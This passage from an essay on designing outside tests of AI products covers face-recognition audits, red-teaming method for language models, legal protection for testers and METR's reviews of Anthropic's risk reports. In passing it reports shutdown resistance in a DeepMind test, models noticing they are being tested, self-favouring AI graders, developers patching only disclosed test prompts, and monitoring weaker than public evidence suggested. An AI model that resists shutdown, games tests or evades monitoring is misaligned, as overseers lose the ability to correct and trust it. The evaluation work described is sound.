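Amazon could still have argued that people check the matches, because the redesigned test measures only the software. Answering that argument would take a separate experiment in which trained officers look at search results without knowing whether the right person is among them, and the tester counts how often they pick the wrong person.

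The objection about outdated software would also have remained. Amazon could have released a new version the day after the test, and only repeating the test would have shown whether that version was better.

### The same procedure for a language model

Most current guidance on testing language models does not directly cover the tests that cause these disputes. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and warn that meeting the criteria is not sufficient for a red-team exercise. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that also focuses on benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union,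 is meant for outside evaluators but excludes red-team tests. Much of the advice on settings still applies to red-teaming.

**Interfaces.** The tester should run a paired test of the consumer app and the developer interface, and record which company hosted the model. The International Network points out that different hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. This matters for tests like the 2024 test of election answers, which reached Google's model through a third-party service.

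McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to list the safeguards that were on during each test, and ideally to test with and without them. A model can look more dangerous with its safeguards on. On two chemical and biological tests, an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without.

An outside tester usually cannot turn the safeguards off. Casper, Ezell and colleagues explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study a model's filters separately from the rest of the system. Such a tester can still report how the product behaves, but should state what access they had and avoid conclusions about the underlying model.

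The test plan should include the original instructions, several paraphrases, and a version that leaves no ambiguity about what the model may do. If the failure disappears in the unambiguous version, as the resistance to shutdown did in Google DeepMind's test, the tester should describe it as a problem with ambiguous instructions.

Testing paraphrases of a request helps avoid basing a finding on one unlucky wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that researchers who ran each task five times found that AI agents often handled technical faults but failed when a request was reworded.

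Red teams commonly rewrite a prompt until the model fails. This is a good way to show that a failure is possible, but the final prompts' failure rate will look high. To estimate a rate, the International Network advises evaluators to refine their prompts on one set of tasks and report results only from another. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final result as a starting point, but this may be too few for a small test. If 25 of 100 tasks are kept, a failure rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

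**Attempts.** The tester should report the chance of at least one failure in, say, one, ten and 100 attempts, and calculate it separately for each prompt. If a prompt failed c times in n attempts, the estimate for k attempts is:

chance of at least one failure in k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and k cannot be larger than n. The tester then averages the result over all prompts.

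Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts 20 times each. Ten of them fail half the time and the other 90 never fail, so the overall failure rate is 5%. Treating all attempts as alike would give a 40% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts at the same prompt (1 − 0.95^10). Calculating the chance separately for each prompt and averaging the results gives 10%. A company could rightly object to the 40% figure, because repeating the 90 prompts that never fail still produces no failures.

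**Graders.** When another AI model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how closely the human and AI marks agree. They cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably.

People need to check the answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a grader flags 110 of 10,000 answers, and people find that only ten are real failures. They then read a random 300 of the other 9,890 answers and find no failures. The grader could still have missed nearly 100, ten times as many as it found. To be 95% confident that it missed fewer than ten, they would have to read about 2,560 of those answers. This is a strong argument for using software checks instead of an AI grader wherever the failure leaves a clear trace, such as a deleted file.

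**Signs of test awareness.** The tester should also report how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The International Network cautions that a count of zero does not prove the model was unaware of being tested.

### Costs and limits

Computing costs for a face recognition test are small. At the ACLU's average price per image, the redesigned test with three databases and 7,900 politicians would have cost about $50 to run. But finding and checking an older photograph of each politician, at three minutes apiece, would take about 400 hours. ISO/IEC also charges 204 Swiss francs for the general biometric standard and 135 for the one on demographic groups.

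The number of answers in a test of a language model grows quickly. Two hundred prompts in two wordings each, tried ten times in the app and ten times through the developer interface, produce 8,000 answers. If the tester has to enter the 4,000 app attempts by hand at two minutes each, those alone take about 133 hours.

Small groups can't always afford to do all of this, but some tests that fall short still deserve attention. The ACLU spent $12.33 on a test that showed Rekognition could match members of Congress with strangers' arrest photographs at the default setting. The most important steps are also the least expensive: saving the documentation, keeping the scores and publishing them at every threshold.

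A campaign group may instead hesitate because a full table is harder to turn into a simple headline. "Falsely matched 28 members of Congress" is easier to remember than two error rates at five settings, and the table includes the vendor's most favorable number. But the vendor will probably publish that number anyway, as Amazon did within days, and leave out the missed matches. Adding the four words "at the default setting" to the headline makes the settings objection much weaker.

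Results also go out of date. A tester who keeps the scripts and photographs can easily repeat a face recognition test after each update, but companies can change a chatbot without much notice. A customer with unusual settings will still need its own test. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for building such a test around an organisation's own goals.

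No test design can settle how many errors are acceptable, or whether a false match is worse than a missed one. ISO/IEC explains how to measure a difference between demographic groups but does not specify how large a difference is acceptable, so regulators and buyers can set their own limits. The ACLU and Amazon could have agreed on every number in the redesigned test and still disagreed about whether the police should use face recognition.

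## Access, advance notice and legal protection for outside testers

A tester who publishes results at every threshold may still not know which threshold is used in practice. The vendor or its customers have that information, and usually neither has to reveal it. British police refused to give reporters their threshold, and Amazon did not disclose which police forces used Rekognition. The vendor may not know the threshold either, because customers of a cloud service can change it without telling anyone. A freedom of information request might get the setting from a police force, but not from a private company.

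Contracts can also restrict outside testing. Since the 1980s, some database companies have forbidden customers to publish speed tests without permission. These terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose results had embarrassed Oracle. Testers who break a company's terms can lose their accounts or be sued. OpenAI accused The New York Times of breaking its terms to get ChatGPT to reproduce articles.

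*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared AI audits with audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. All the audit systems it surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter a building or read the accounts. Campaign groups and journalists who test AI products rarely have anything similar.

In a dispute about settings, the most useful access may be fairly modest. Casper and colleagues distinguish "white-box" access to a model's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access to documents, deployment details and the company's own test results. White-box access lets auditors, for example, retrain a model to look for hidden abilities. A page from the deployment records could show which threshold a customer uses, and the vendor could share it without exposing the model.

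### Notice before publication

The *Gender Shades* auditors borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security, a procedure in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a version of their paper that did not name the companies. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies 52 days later, on 9 February 2018. The auditors presented the paper at a conference on 24 February and published IBM's updated results alongside their own.

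The testers used the products through the developer interface, as a programmer building an app would. This gave them direct access without special permission and avoided using a finished product in ways its maker had not advertised. It also matched the harm they were concerned about, because a programmer who buys biased software passes the bias on to everyone who uses the app.

IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days, so none had released a fix when the newspaper named them. The auditors believed that naming competitors together would push each to improve, and all three did. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did worse than those three in 2018. That is consistent with the auditors' theory but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017.

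In computer security, advance notice protects users from attackers who would exploit a flaw before the company could fix it. This reason applies to a prompt that gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot, but hardly to software that mislabels women as men, which gives attackers little to exploit. For tests of that kind, notice mainly improves accuracy, because the company can point out mistakes and the tester can ask in writing which setting customers use and print the answer. If the ACLU had done this in 2018, Amazon would have had to choose between thresholds of 80%, 95% and 99% before the story came out.

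Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test can change a model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The three companies did not have the *Gender Shades* portraits, which gave some protection against this, but parliaments publish such portraits on their websites. The second audit used the same faces as the first, so it could not show on its own how much results had improved for other people.

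A tester can guard against this by disclosing only part of the evidence. Suppose a tester has 200 prompts that reliably make a chatbot fail, sends the company a random 100 of them, and keeps the rest. After the update, the tester tries them all again:

| | Prompts sent to the company | Prompts kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Failed before the update | 100 | 100 |
| Still fail after it | 5 | 70 |
| Apparently fixed | 95% | 30% |

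The company could truthfully announce that it had fixed 95% of the reported failures, even though results on the prompts the tester withheld suggest that the update fixed about 30% of failures of this kind, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 40%. The prompts must reliably trigger the failure before the update, because one that triggers it only half the time will often seem fixed when nothing has changed. If the flaw is dangerous, the tester should hand over every prompt and write new ones for the second test, since the company cannot block an attack it doesn't know about.

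### X Corp.'s lawsuit against a critic

Notice also gives a hostile company time to prepare legal action. In July 2023 X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform and later tested ChatGPT using invented teenage personas. X alleged that the Center had broken its terms of service by using software to collect posts, and had used someone else's login to get data from a social media analysis company. X sought compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

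Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed X's case in March 2024. He wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on a California law against lawsuits that aim to silence public debate. X sought money it had lost because advertisers read the reports, and the scraping itself had not caused that loss. X appealed.

The ruling is encouraging for testers, but companies can still use terms of service against them. Breyer did not hold that researchers may ignore a ban on scraping. A company would be in a stronger legal position if it sued over the cost of the scraping itself or closed the tester's account. The protection also depends on where the company sues. X brought a separate case in Texas against Media Matters, a group that had reported seeing advertisements beside extremist posts. X raised a misuse objection there, saying that the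 group had manufactured these pairings by following an unusual set of accounts and refreshing the page repeatedly. A federal judge let that case proceed in August 2024. By then Media Matters had already laid off staff, which it blamed on the legal attacks against it.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith and follow normal rules for disclosing flaws, and not to close those people's accounts for the testing. Both promises are necessary because red teams have to send the kind of prompts that a company's automatic systems treat as abuse, and testers who lose their accounts cannot finish the work even if they are protected from lawsuits.

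One objection to protecting testers is that anyone caught asking for weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or nonprofits vouch for testers, and give suspended testers a proper appeal. Vouching would help academics more than small campaign groups or lone programmers, who may have no institution behind them. A promise not to sue is easier to extend to everyone, since a court can look at what the person did.

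A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), proposed ways to handle flaws after testers find them. It called for a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports about more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports on to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. The form would also help with disputes over settings, because if every report includes the system, the version and the steps needed to repeat the failure, the company can check at once whether the tester used the same product as its customers.

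### What companies and laws have adopted

OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined researchers' request for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, largely because their difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans, which left the companies to fix the problem.

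Lawmakers have done more to require audits than to protect uninvited testers. New York City requires bias audits of software that helps employers choose staff. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders access to data from large platforms, but Raji and colleagues criticised it for giving special access only to academic researchers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois was the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

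How much such audits reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what the public gets to read. Raji and colleagues list these among the features that determine whether audits work in other industries. They cite a consulting firm's audit of the hiring software company HireVue as a warning about letting the audited company control publication. An audit requirement alone also doesn't help a journalist whose account the developer has closed.

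Some developers have voluntarily given evaluators access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in early 2026 that looked at the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

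### What METR saw at Anthropic

In a METR review dated 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They did not have the new employee-like access and worked only from the confidential internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

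Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone with only the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much, which would become a serious mistake once the models were more capable.

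Outsiders cannot check whether the examples justify the reviewers' change of mind. The public report left out specific ways to disable the monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. Anthropic's reason for withholding these details was sensible, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it did not, and it made no redactions to the text.

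The newer arrangement removed the veto. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or the design of its models, and METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

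The public nevertheless saw less of the evidence in the next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing the redactions in this way is much better than redacting silently, but readers still cannot analyse the missing evidence themselves.

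A dispute about one threshold shows how much can depend on material withheld from the public. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the central estimate in the private report was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than two" is correct for 1.97, but "about two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

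Access can also compromise testers' independence. Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at will. He quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. He thought METR might have to step aside if it were held to accountants' standards.

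The point about withdrawal is strong, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has something to lose by offending it. But the record so far does not suggest that METR has gone easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Two more critical reviews followed in October and November. A harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and the company wants to release it.

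### Testing without permission

The ACLU needed only an ordinary account to test Rekognition, so it did not have to ask Amazon what to study or when to publish. If it had depended on privileged access, Amazon could have refused or allowed only a test at a 99% confidence threshold. Outsiders may also ask questions that insiders neglect. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST had been testing face recognition software for years but did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests until after *Gender Shades*.

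Outside tests are also easier to check. If a tester publishes the prompts, settings and scores, a sceptic can rerun the test, which is impossible with a finding that rests on redacted examples. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

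Another reason for openness, from Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can verify a company's accounts privately because accountants largely agree on how to do it, but a private verdict on a model depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers dispute that judgement and develop better methods. Her argument is strongest for new kinds of risk and weaker for routine measurements, such as counting false matches in a police database, which an inspector with access to the records could do reliably in private.

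Outsiders cannot find out everything this way. For example, they could not have learned the threshold that British police used, or how often real users send a given prompt. The New York Times obtained a sample of real ChatGPT conversations only by suing OpenAI. Few testers have such a lawsuit, but Casper and colleagues describe less drastic ways to share sensitive material, such as secure rooms and interfaces that let auditors analyse a system without copying it. An inspector could read the logs in a secure room and publish only the threshold and the error counts. The ACLU or a newspaper could then repeat its own test at that threshold without seeing any customer's data.
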